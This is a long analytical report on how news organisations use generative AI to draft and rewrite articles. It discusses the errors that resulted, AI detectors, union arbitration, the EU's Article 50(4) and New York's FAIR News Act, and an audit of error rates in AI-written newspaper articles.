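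According to TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'*, an editor enters the web addresses of one or more stories and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool then writes versions of 200 to 1,500 words, and can also produce a bullet-point summary, a short video script, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. In April it cut a *Herald* story of nearly 1,100 words, about a supermarket chain that might retire its customer weighing scales, to 212 words of bullet points. McClatchy was also experimenting with generating drafts from reporters' notes, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Newspaper Chain's Reporters Withhold Their Bylines to Protest 'AI-Assisted' Articles* (2026).

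Under McClatchy's policy, editors review AI output before publication. In practice, the company has also had reporters review the tool's rewrites of their own work. The *Bee*'s newsroom discovered the tool when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own article, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*.

McClatchy's newspapers differ in how they disclose the software to readers. The *Herald* labels the articles as "produced using AI based on original work by" the named reporter. The *Bee*'s union members withheld their bylines, so its versions carry an editor's name and the words "produced with AI assistance". At the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, the articles carried a generic AI byline until February, when McClatchy started using reporters' names, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize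 after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*.

Some of the articles may carry no AI label. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told colleagues in March that reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had rewritten drafts so heavily that they used only their own bylines. In April, an update to the tool removed the automatic AI disclaimer from the Google explainers, so a journalist now has to remember to add it.

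In April the tool wrote four of the company's top five articles, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. Mills Rodrigo cites an analysis that found AI-generated content made up as much as a fifth of the articles on the *Herald* and *Kansas City Star* sites.

### The Swalwell article in The Sacramento Bee

Also in April, the *Bee* used the tool to produce an article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a congressman who later resigned. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the AI version before publication but missed the mistake, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The *Bee* later removed the line but published no correction, apparently violating McClatchy's policy.

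Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice-president for local news, replied that "our journalists reviewed this article before publication and confirmed it was factual". He said the *Bee* had changed the article because an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

Farmer treats the problem as one of clarity, but if the sentence attributed one woman's experience to another, it was false and needed a correction. Who said what is among the most important facts in an article about what several anonymous women say a man did to them. His statement that journalists had confirmed the article doesn't settle the matter, because the version they confirmed contained the faulty sentence. CNET had given the same kind of assurance about its finance explainers.

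This casts more doubt on human review than CNET's errors did, because the *Bee*'s reviewers had done the reporting and knew the women's accounts, while CNET's editors worked on generic subjects without notes.

Other known errors are smaller. Evening roundups in the *Bee* mixed up the days of the week. AI-written lists based on staff stories sometimes got details slightly wrong, reporters said in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). The *Centre Daily Times* published an AI-written article for Memorial Day visitors to a military museum, and its main news was that the museum was still closed. The article was accurate, but an editor might reasonably have questioned the need for it because a reporter had already written that the museum would not reopen until the following year.

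### News summaries and press releases

The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI for even shorter pieces, the 150-word news summaries it calls "cheats". Arana (2026) writes in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the trial's guardrails. Keeping drafts short therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, even though an editor can read 150 words in under a minute.

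Newsquest, a large British regional publisher, assigns AI drafting to particular staff. Maher, in *Newsquest now employing 36 ‘AI-assisted reporters’*, reports that their number had risen to 36 from seven at the end of 2023. These journalists paste a press release or other information into the company's publishing system, which drafts a story. They then have to check that the facts and quotes are correct.

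This comes from a conference talk by Toby Granville, Newsquest's editorial development director, not a written policy. It doesn't specify whether the journalists check anything beyond the press release.

### Quartz's 52 stories in a day

Quartz, a business news site, publishes many articles and uses the least dependable source material. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles on 8 October 2026 under the name Cris Tolomia, covering dog breeds, energy, drug research, share prices and cybersecurity. Waugh estimated Tolomia's output at about 20,000 words a day, most of it rewritten from other sources. The site gave no biography or email address for Tolomia. Waugh inferred the use of AI from the volume and from a detector that classed one feature as entirely AI-written.

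If Tolomia spent an eight-hour day doing nothing but checking, without a break, each of the 52 stories would get a little over nine minutes. That is the most one person could give each story in a normal working day, because choosing subjects, prompting the software and publishing would take up some of that time. A twelve-hour day would raise the limit to just under 14 minutes. Colleagues could add time, if any of them check the articles.

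At 20,000 words, the average story is about 385 words long and takes a minute and a half to read. If it makes 15 factual claims, the remaining time allows 30 seconds to check each one. A quick reader could compare the story with its source article in that time, but could not phone anyone or find out whether the source was right. A *Fortune* editor also noted for his speed with AI produced more than 600 articles in eight months, or three to four per working day, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*.

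Quartz had published AI articles under its previous owner, G/O Media. *AI-generated articles appearing on Quartz* (Roush, 2025) reported that a "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" produced 22 in one day in January 2025, with a note calling the project experimental. Gizmodo's *Quartz's New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop* reported that Quartz had published the same story about Samsung phones twice, under different headlines. Futurism traced one article to Devdiscourse, a website that also seemed to be machine-written and had illustrated the story with an AI image full of garbled lettering. G/O Media did not respond to Futurism's questions.

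G/O Media sold Quartz to the Canadian software company Redbrick that April, and nearly all the staff lost their jobs. Critics said G/O Media's chief executive had filled a dying brand with "AI slop". He replied that the site had been in a "rather dire" state when G/O Media bought it in 2022, Tobitt reports in *G/O Media CEO says future for Quartz ‘extremely bright’*.

### The case for AI drafts

Quinn's best argument is that without AI, the stories it drafts would often not be written at all. His newsroom had about 400 employees in the late 1990s and has 71 now, and it closed most of its suburban bureaus more than a decade ago. The AI drafts have restored some of the coverage those bureaus provided. For a resident of Lorain County, a plainly written article about the sheriff's cruisers is better than none, provided it is accurate.

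Publishers also say the software gives reporters more time for reporting. Atassi described Drown sitting at kitchen tables with farmers who feared losing their land to a large industrial development. Granville said Newsquest's AI-assisted reporters let their colleagues spend more time "knocking on doors".

Whether that happens depends on what managers do with the time. Quinn has said from the start that he does not want to replace journalists or cut their numbers, and he credits AI with helping the paper keep its staff. McClatchy said in the spring that it had 35 more reporting positions than a year before, but in September it laid off more than 90 journalists. Keierleber (2026) notes in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* that an unnamed person close to the decision told *The New York Times* the layoffs were not about AI. Even if that is right, the layoffs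 weaken the company's promise of human review. The *Idaho Statesman* lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, which left one editor to review whatever the tool produces.

Finally, the publishers argue that they use AI only on facts their own journalists have gathered. "We don't trust the AI for any original stuff," Quinn told the Post. Vetter said McClatchy's tool does "reformatting" that is "faster and more accurate than doing it manually".

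McClatchy's executives also made a commercial case for using AI, quite openly. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," Eric Nelson, a vice-president for local news, told staff in March. (Inventory is the trade's word for advertising space.) So far, the extra stories have not reversed the company's decline. In November executives told staff that paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17 per cent in a year and unique visitors by 39 per cent. Changes at Google were also taking traffic from publishers, so it is unclear from these figures whether the AI articles slowed the losses or added to them.

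### Objections from staff and unions

Several McClatchy reporters say the tool has added to their work instead of saving time, because they have to check and correct its versions of stories they had already finished. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* reports that some have refused to use it for that reason. The *Bee*'s union discussed an alternative with management, in which an editor who wants a shorter version would ask the reporter to write it.

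Bylines have caused the most open conflict. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the *Bee* and vice-chair of its union, said that putting her name on a story she did not write "feels like a lie". Nelson wanted reporters' names on the articles because they signal "authority" to Google. But a byline also tells readers who is responsible for an article, so using one to improve a search ranking stakes the reporter's reputation on text that somebody else ordered. At the *Idaho Statesman*, reporters worried that anyone who withheld a byline would fall behind in the page-view counts that managers track, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

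Lange also objects on behalf of the people she interviews, and would do so even if the software never made a mistake. She has written about families of people killed in traffic, and now has to warn them that her employer may feed their story to a chatbot and publish it as "five key takeaways".

In Cleveland, one staff member told the Post that AI tools risked turning the paper into a "content farm" and depriving younger journalists of on-the-job training. Less training could also reduce accuracy, because reviewers need to recognize when a sentence claims more than the notes support. Quinn has suggested giving the rewriting job to new graduates so they can learn what makes a good story. They might learn this, but until they did, the least experienced person in the newsroom would be the first to check the drafts.

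Nick Diakopoulos, a researcher who helped test AI tools on the TikTok documents, is concerned about what the drafts leave out. He told the Post that AI struggles to judge which sources are credible and what matters to a particular community. He said readers might learn what happened without a good sense of why it mattered. Quinn responds that people still write the paper's more in-depth stories, at least for now.

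### Is rewriting safer than drafting from general knowledge?

CNET's tool wrote explainers without a finished article to work from. A model that rewrites a reported story is less likely to invent facts, because the story supplies them. The small test by Yu and colleagues supports this, since the AI systems in it answered correctly once they had the source.

Rewriting also makes the reviewer's job easier. An editor comparing the *Herald*'s 212-word summary with its original has to read about 1,300 words, which takes five or six minutes. CNET's editors would first have had to find a source for each claim.

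The remaining errors are harder to notice. The tools that Hagar and colleagues tested made attribution errors even when given the source documents. Such errors are probably rarer in rewrites, because shortening one article is easier than answering questions from hundreds of documents. But the *Bee*'s error was similar. The women's accounts were in the reporting, and the software apparently joined parts that belonged to different people. McClatchy had told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

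A model's draft can also lack facts that a reporter on the beat would know, because the newsroom did not give them to the model. *The Baltimore Sun* published an AI-generated article that criticised Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, for not saying exactly when homicides had fallen by half. A union representative said in Baltimore Brew's *Union denounces AI-generated news stories as Baltimore Sun management predicts more* (2026) that the *Sun* had reported extensively on the decline and had the figures.

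These cases suggest that rewriting is safer than CNET's method when the source is the outlet's own edited story and the reviewer compares the two texts. Quartz's rewrites don't meet the first condition because they draw on other publishers' work, and neither do rewrites of press releases, which haven't been through a newsroom's checks. The cases don't show how much safer rewriting is. To measure that, an outlet would have to give the same model the same subjects with and without a finished article, and have someone count the errors without knowing which drafts were which.

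When the tool rewrites a story for five audiences, it can copy an error in the original into all five versions, and someone then has to find and correct each one. A single CNET explainer did not carry this risk. In contract talks reported in January 2026, McClatchy declined to set a policy on correcting AI-created work.

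## Who enforces the rules?

News organisations mostly enforce their own AI rules. An editor can discipline a reporter or stop using a freelancer, but when managers ignore a policy they wrote themselves, usually nobody can overrule them. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, makes this complaint about newsrooms and their guidelines in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*: "They can change them at will, and they're not enforceable." That is true of most policies, although union contracts, press councils and, since August 2026, European law give some outsiders a say.

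### Discipline and registers of AI use

Newsrooms usually penalize whoever used the software when they publish an AI error. Ars Technica dismissed a reporter, for example, and *Berlingske* suspended a journalist. An employer can act quickly and ask for evidence that outsiders never see, such as the reporter's notes and chatbot history.

Fear of losing their jobs probably makes some reporters check more carefully. It does less to prevent mistakes that people don't know they are making, as when Benj Edwards mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase for a blogger's own words. It also gives anyone who later finds an error a reason to keep quiet. Peter Vandermeersch noticed false quotations in two of his newsletter posts and did not correct them.

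A register of AI use, like the one at the *Financial Times*, is most useful after an error. NTB, the Norwegian news agency, had to review other reports after it sent out false quotations attributed to Telenor. With a complete register, it could have gone straight to the ones made with AI.

However, a register misses any use that journalists don't log. The NTB journalist had already ignored the rule about using in-house tools, and someone who breaks that rule is unlikely to record doing so. Software can log each use automatically, but only in tools the newsroom controls.

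### Declarations by freelancers and suppliers

Outlets cannot watch freelancers work, so some ask contributors to declare whether they used AI. *The Washington Post* requires this of guest writers. An outlet cannot tell from a declaration alone whether it is true, but a false one gives the outlet clear grounds to stop working with the contributor. King Features dismissed Marco Buscaglia, who had not disclosed his use of AI, but only after two newspapers had printed his work, which listed books that do not exist.

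Declarations also depend on contributors knowing what they are declaring. Crikey had not sent Jo Tarnawsky its AI guidelines before she submitted her article. A writer who thinks of ChatGPT as a grammar checker may honestly answer that AI did not write the piece, even if ChatGPT reworded half the sentences. Editors would do better to ask which tools the writer used, for which tasks, and where each quotation came from, because they can check the quotations against their sources.

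When material is syndicated, a declaration of AI use has to pass through another company. European publishers now have a legal reason to put that declaration in writing. *EU AI Act update*, a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, recommends reviewing contracts with journalists and distributors so that whoever makes the decisions also has the duty to label AI content.

### AI detectors

Editors who doubt a declaration about AI use can run the text through an AI detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote it. In *Wired*'s two known cases, detectors rated the invented feature by "Margaux Blanchard" as probably human-written and the book extract that the magazine retracted in 2026 as AI-written. The first result was apparently wrong, and outsiders can't tell whether the second was right.

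False alarms are a serious problem even for a good detector if few of the texts it checks are AI-written. Suppose an opinion page receives 1,000 submissions, and its detector catches 90 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If 100 submissions are AI-written, the detector flags 90 of them and 9 human texts, so one flag in 11 is wrong. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 10 human texts, so more than a third of the flagged texts are human. These figures are hypothetical, and real rates depend on the product and the kind of text. False alarms may also be more common for non-native speakers of English, as Santiago Schnell pointed out in defence of his essay.

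Writers can also evade detectors easily by running a draft through one before submitting it and rewording the flagged passages until the score falls. CNET's owner planned to use its "AI likeness" score in much the same way.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would show only whether a person or an AI wrote the words. It would not flag a false date that a reporter had copied from a chatbot into their own sentence, and it would have very little text to analyze if the only AI-generated part of an article were a single invented quotation. Editors can reasonably ask for notes and recordings after a high score, but the score is weak grounds for dismissing anyone, especially a writer who can produce them.

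### The Politico arbitration

Managers can use discipline, declarations and detectors to control other people, but a union contract can also bind the managers themselves. The best-documented case is at Politico, the American political news site, whose union negotiated an article on AI in its first contract, ratified in 2024.

According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that significantly affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires any AI Politico uses in newsgathering to comply with the site's ethical standards and include human oversight.

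The union filed its first grievances in August 2024 over two products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of that year's Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited the work of Politico's journalists. The tool wrote a detailed report about lobbying by a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild", according to a Semafor account relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Union members printed out such inventions and posted them around the newsroom.

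When management did not resolve the grievances, the union took them to arbitration, where a private adjudicator decides whether an employer has broken the contract. The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. By the union's account, he found that Politico had introduced both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. Politico had published Live Summaries without human editing and had not corrected factual errors in them. The Report-Builder's output had received no editorial review despite "glaring errors". He wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

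Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision and would follow through on it. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces their statement in full. The statement refers only to "some AI-powered products" and does not discuss the errors. Most of it is about adapting quickly to new technology.

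Negotiating a remedy took another six months. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This is a much stronger remedy than a correction, since neither product can make further errors. But it came about 21 months after the first grievance, too late to help readers who had relied on the summaries in 2024.

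The finding on oversight is also narrower than the union's celebrations suggest. No editor had reviewed either tool's output before readers saw it, so the arbitrator did not have to decide how thorough a review must be. If Politico had asked someone to glance at each summary, the union would have had a harder case on the oversight clause, although it could still have complained about the lack of notice and bargaining.

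Other unions have also negotiated AI clauses. Schleuss told Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that the NewsGuild had 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. The union wants AI limited to "assistance, not for original work creation", the same limit most newsroom policies set in 2023. Employers don't always agree to such terms, and McClatchy declined even to set a policy on corrections.

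### Press councils

In many countries, readers can complain about an article to a press council, a body usually set up by the industry to apply a written code. The council asks the outlet for an explanation and, if it upholds the complaint, normally requires a correction or the publication of its ruling. It doesn't need a special clause on AI to deal with a quotation invented by a chatbot, because rules on accuracy already cover invented quotations. The first clause of the code applied by Britain's main press regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, requires publications to "take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information".

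The phrase "take care" is more useful for enforcement than most AI policies because it lets the regulator ask what someone did to check a claim. But membership is voluntary, and *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* have never joined. The regulator also relies mainly on complaints, so it is better at handling one from a misquoted company than at finding mistakes no one has noticed. The United States has no national press council, and the Society of Professional Journalists' ethics code is only advisory.

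### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act now requires organisations to tell readers when an AI system has generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. An organisation is exempt if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, provided that a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for the publication.

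This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments adopted that summer postponed only one of the transparency duties in Article 50, the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and only for systems already on the market. A newspaper does not have to label AI articles it published before August, but the duty applies to an article it generated in July and published in September.

The exemption gives publishers a reason to have someone review AI text, but the Act does not specify how thorough the review must be. The article alone might let an editor skim a draft, approve it and publish it without a label. The European Commission (2026) interpreted the exemption far more strictly in guidelines published on 20 July. It defines human review as someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examining a text's substance, and calls fact-checking "a minimum requirement". Checking spelling,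 automated review, "cursory editorial approval" and merely having an editorial policy do not qualify.

On paper, this is stricter than most newsrooms' own rules. Of the ten European policies that Kaffee and colleagues compared, only the BBC's required the person overseeing AI output to assess its accuracy. The Commission also covers changes made after approval, which those policies mostly overlook. If software substantially changes a text after an editor approves it, the exemption no longer applies. A newspaper that edits a story and then has AI cut it to a 200-word summary must review the summary too, or label it.

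The guidelines still leave publishers considerable discretion. They do not specify what the checker must compare the text with, so an editor might claim to have fact-checked a draft against the press release it came from. They also allow media companies to rely on their "existing editorial processes and standards". The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, a voluntary agreement that companies can use to show compliance, has a similar provision, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. An outlet whose existing process is a quick read by whoever is on duty could cite these passages, but it would have to explain why that was not the cursory approval that the Commission rules out. Courts may have to settle the matter, because the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of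 the Act.

Even on the strictest reading, Article 50(4) does not require publishers to check anything. A publisher that does not want to pay for fact-checking can label its AI articles instead, and one that checks an article but misses a mistake has not broken this law. An outlet that labels all its AI text anyway gains nothing from the exemption.

Some of the most familiar uses of AI may also fall outside the article. The Commission's long list of public-interest topics includes politics, health, consumer safety and economic developments open to public debate. But CNET's explainer on compound interest covered neither a development nor a debate, so a publisher could argue that it would not have needed a label. A news summary that a chatbot generates for one user does not count as published text, so the article does not cover such summaries from the chatbots that some newsrooms offer their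 readers.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, enforce the duty in most cases. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone who suspects a breach. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

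An authority would have to find out whether AI was involved in an unlabelled article, and whether anyone checked the text, to judge whether the article qualified for the exemption. Publishers that have not signed the code of practice can expect more requests for information. A register like the one at the *Financial Times* would help an outlet answer these requests, particularly if the register also recorded who checked each article and against which sources.

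### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature passed a similar but simpler bill on 5 June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08451*. The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires a conspicuous label at the top of any news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The bill covers any news content accessible in the state, including sports and entertainment. The state's attorney general could ask a court to order an outlet to comply, and the court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

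An earlier version, announced in February, would have required a human employee with editorial control to review all AI-created material before publication, according to the New York State Senate. Legislators dropped that requirement, along with others on protecting sources and telling staff about AI tools.

The final New York bill also has an exemption, for content eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only what a person has created, so this exemption depends on how much a person contributed to the writing, while the European one depends on whether someone checked the text. The table shows how the two would treat the same AI draft on a matter of public interest. The entries for Europe follow the Commission's guidelines, and those for New York are a reading of the bill, which no court has interpreted.

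| What the editor does with the draft | EU, Article 50(4) | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes it unread | Label | Label |
| Reads it quickly and approves it unchanged | Label | Label |
| Fact-checks every claim and changes nothing | No label | Label |
| Rewrites it thoroughly without checking the facts | Label | Probably no label |

The European rule is better for accuracy. New York's would tell readers more about authorship, but an outlet could avoid the label by rewording a draft without fixing its errors.

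Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, which would take effect 60 days after she signed it. She recently signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers, but in November she vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users about possible inaccuracies. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought it "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges" because it applied to all generative AI regardless of context. The news bill is narrower than the one she vetoed, but American courts protect news more strongly than advertising, so the constitutional objection to it may be stronger.

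### The press-freedom argument

Opponents of the New York bill argue that the First Amendment bars the government from telling a newspaper what to print, even if it is only a label. *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, relies on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*. In that 1974 case, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The article predicts that courts will apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

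Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that requiring newsrooms to label their use of generative AI, but no other technology, makes them take a position in a public controversy. He also worries that court orders could stop an outlet from publishing material, and that officials might use that power against critical coverage.

A legal duty to check AI text, like the one in February's version of the bill, would raise a more serious problem than a labeling requirement, because an official would need to see unpublished drafts, notes and chatbot logs to find out whether an editor had checked a story. Some of those records might identify confidential sources, and the story might be about that official. Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, objects that even the final bill "enables the state's attorney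 general to investigate how news stories are gathered and reported".

Courts already examine editing in some libel cases, but those cases begin with someone who claims that a false statement harmed them. Under the New York bill, the attorney general would not have to prove that anyone had been harmed. Europe's exemption creates a milder form of the same problem, because a publisher that relies on it may have to show an authority how it edits, though it can avoid this by labelling the article.

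Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, thinks a regulator probably cannot establish how much AI went into each article, and asks whether "substantially" covers using AI for grammar or research. The R Street Institute argues in *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets, which have the fewest people to keep records.

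Schleuss supports the bill because it would let someone outside the newsroom act when managers ignore their own guidelines. Rottman would rather protect collective bargaining, which has produced the strongest AI rules so far without giving officials any power over what newspapers print. Protecting collective bargaining would do little for most American journalists, because only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review.

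## Do the rules reduce published errors?

No published study appears to compare a newsroom's error rates before and after it adopted rules on generative AI, or those of outlets with and without such rules. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 40,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 for AI-generated text and called the effectiveness of newsroom policies uncertain, but it did not check the articles for errors.

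The journalism researcher Scott Maier wrote in Nieman Reports in 2009 that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence, and when reporters and editors have to answer for mistakes. This gives some reason to expect that a rule would reduce errors if it got people to do either. But many AI rules require only human oversight, and nobody has measured how much rechecking they produce.

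### AI text in 1,528 American newspapers

The closest evidence comes from an audit by Jenna Russell and seven colleagues, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, released in October 2025 and later revised. From a list of 6,175 newspaper websites, they kept the 1,528 with a working news feed. Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each newspaper about twice a week, 186,507 in all, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram attributed 9.1 per cent of the articles at least partly to AI. It labelled 5.2 per cent AI-generated and 3.9 per cent mixed, meaning that it attributed some passages to a person and others to AI.

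AI text was much rarer at large newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7 per cent of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000, and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues suggest that large national newspapers enforce stricter limits on automation. If so, the rules at least restrict how much AI text gets published.

The difference is less certain than it looks, because it rests on only 24 large newspapers and 750 smaller ones. When each newspaper counts once, the average share of flagged articles is 5.0 per cent at the large papers and 8.5 per cent at the others, but the medians are only 1.8 and 2.9 per cent. A few small newspapers use AI for most or all of what they publish, which raises the average for their group. In a statistical test that compares averages, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is about 3 per cent. In a test that compares ranks, which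 gives those few newspapers less weight, it is 63 per cent.

Large newspapers also have more staff, and one with a full copy desk may have little need for AI drafts, whatever its rules. Ansari and colleagues found a similar pattern. Fully AI-written articles became about ten times as common at local outlets after ChatGPT's release, but increased less at major outlets. They mention editorial oversight, publishing standards and explicit policies as possible reasons, but did not test any of them.

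### Errors in 200 articles

Russell and colleagues also checked by hand for false claims in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. With samples of this size, the true ratio between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to about 20 (this calculation is not from the paper), and even 3 would be a large difference.

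*The Advocate-Messenger* published an article about its own history that wrongly said it appeared in print five days a week. It appears twice a week. In a *Suncoast News* report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations were either missing from the transcript or worded differently there. A *Los Angeles Sentinel* article said 52 per cent of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the correct figure was 19 per cent.

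The *Sentinel*'s sentence begins "We know that", which sounds like something a speaker said. If so, the reporter should have checked the figure, but it did not come from the software. Russell and colleagues counted factual inaccuracies as hallucinations whoever was responsible, so human-written articles could also contain hallucinations.

The study does not describe hiding Pangram's labels from the people who checked the articles. Checkers who know an article was flagged may look harder for mistakes. The study also does not describe matching the two groups by newspaper or subject. Pangram flagged weather, technology and health stories more often than average, and an article about a health programme usually contains more figures that an outsider can look up than a report on a school concert.

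### Newspapers with and without a policy

In another part of the audit, Russell and colleagues looked up the AI policies of 200 newspapers that had each published an article Pangram flagged. Twelve had a public policy that allowed AI, and two had one that prohibited it. The researchers found no policy on the websites of the other 186. Only seven of the 200 articles disclosed the use of AI.

The two newspapers with bans were the *New York Post* and *The Michigan Daily*, a student paper whose policy lets editors fire anyone who uses generative AI to produce content. Pangram labelled an article from each as AI-generated. This suggests that even a strict ban can fail, although a detector's label is not proof.

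The sample does not show how often bans fail, because it includes only newspapers with at least one article that Pangram flagged. A newspaper whose ban worked perfectly would not be in it. The figure of 186 also leaves out any rules that newspapers gave to staff but did not publish, and it does not measure the share of all American newspapers without a policy.

Russell and colleagues do not report error rates by policy, and twelve newspapers would be too few for a comparison. If 41 per cent of their flagged articles contained an error, that would be about five. A policy that halved the rate would leave two or three, but chance could easily produce the same difference.

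### Mixed articles and human review

The hand check left out the mixed articles, which were 43 per cent of those Pangram flagged. Many uses that newsrooms call assistive would produce mixed articles, for example when a reporter writes a story and has a chatbot tighten some paragraphs. A story that used AI only for research, like the Ars Technica article with the invented quotations, would probably count as human-written.

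The audit therefore compares articles that seem to be written entirely by AI with articles that seem to contain no AI writing. The result supports caution about AI-written articles, but the audit does not test the assumption behind most newsroom rules that assistive use is safer.

Nobody outside the newspapers knows which of the 100 AI-generated articles a person had reviewed, though some newspapers say they review such articles. OregonLive, for example, tells readers when AI has drafted a weather report from National Weather Service data, and its staff review the draft. Finding errors in 41 of the 100 articles would be a terrible result for human review if editors had carefully checked them all, but it would reflect only the software's accuracy if nobody had read any. Russell and colleagues write that human revision did not correct the false claims. This is true of the ones they found, but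 they could not count the errors that editors had already removed.

### Labels from a detector

Pangram seems to flag human-written news very rarely. Its maker reports a false alarm rate of about 0.001 per cent on news articles, and a separate study by Jabarian and Imas measured 0.08 per cent. Even at the higher rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 150 of the 186,507 articles, far fewer than the 17,059 it flagged.

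It is less clear how reliably Pangram identifies AI-generated articles. Russell and colleagues took 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and ran them through GPTZero, a rival detector, which classed 108 of them as human-written. They think the two products treat text that mixes human and AI writing differently. The label also doesn't show whether the newsroom itself used AI. Pangram often flagged obituaries, possibly because grieving families had used a chatbot to write them.

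Two of the audit's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote Pangram's technical report, and the audit lists Pangram Labs among its authors' affiliations. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a finding that undisclosed AI text is common and full of errors. An independent repeat of the audit would therefore be useful, though anyone can check the examples against the published articles.

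Wrong labels could bias the error comparison in either direction. If Pangram mislabelled articles at random, each group contained some of the other's articles, and the real gap in errors is wider than the one Russell and colleagues found. But if Pangram tends to flag vague, padded prose, and careless human writers also produce such prose, then human writers made some of the errors in the AI group, and the real gap is narrower.

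*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) recommends treating a detector's score as a noisy measurement, and cites researchers who corrected Pangram's figures with a standard formula:

*true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

With a false alarm rate of 0.08 per cent and an assumed detection rate of 90 per cent for Pangram, the audit's figure of 9.1 per cent would become (9.1 − 0.08) / (90 − 0.08), or about 10 per cent. This formula corrects an estimate of how much AI text newspapers publish, but it does not show which articles in a sample of 100 were mislabelled.

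Follow-up work in 2026 has concentrated on detection. In June the researchers added articles published up to June 12 and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, according to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026). They announced no new check for errors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested five other detectors on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from November, but used Pangram's labels as the standard. The test therefore measured how closely the detectors agree with Pangram, and they could all be wrong about the same article.

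### Newspaper errors before AI

The 5 per cent error rate that Russell and colleagues found in human-written articles is surprisingly low. In 1936 the American researcher Mitchell Charnley clipped articles from three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for mistakes, and researchers have used his method ever since. The table gives the results of the main American surveys, which Jonathan Stray, a specialist in computational journalism, reproduces from a 2005 paper by Maier.

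| Year | Stories | Stories with an error, according to sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 591 | 46% |
| 1965 | 143 | 41% |
| 1967 | 270 | 54% |
| 1968 | 332 | 60% |
| 1974 | 267 | 52% |
| 1980 | 270 | 47% |
| 1999 | 286 | 55% |
| 2005 | 3,287 | 61% |

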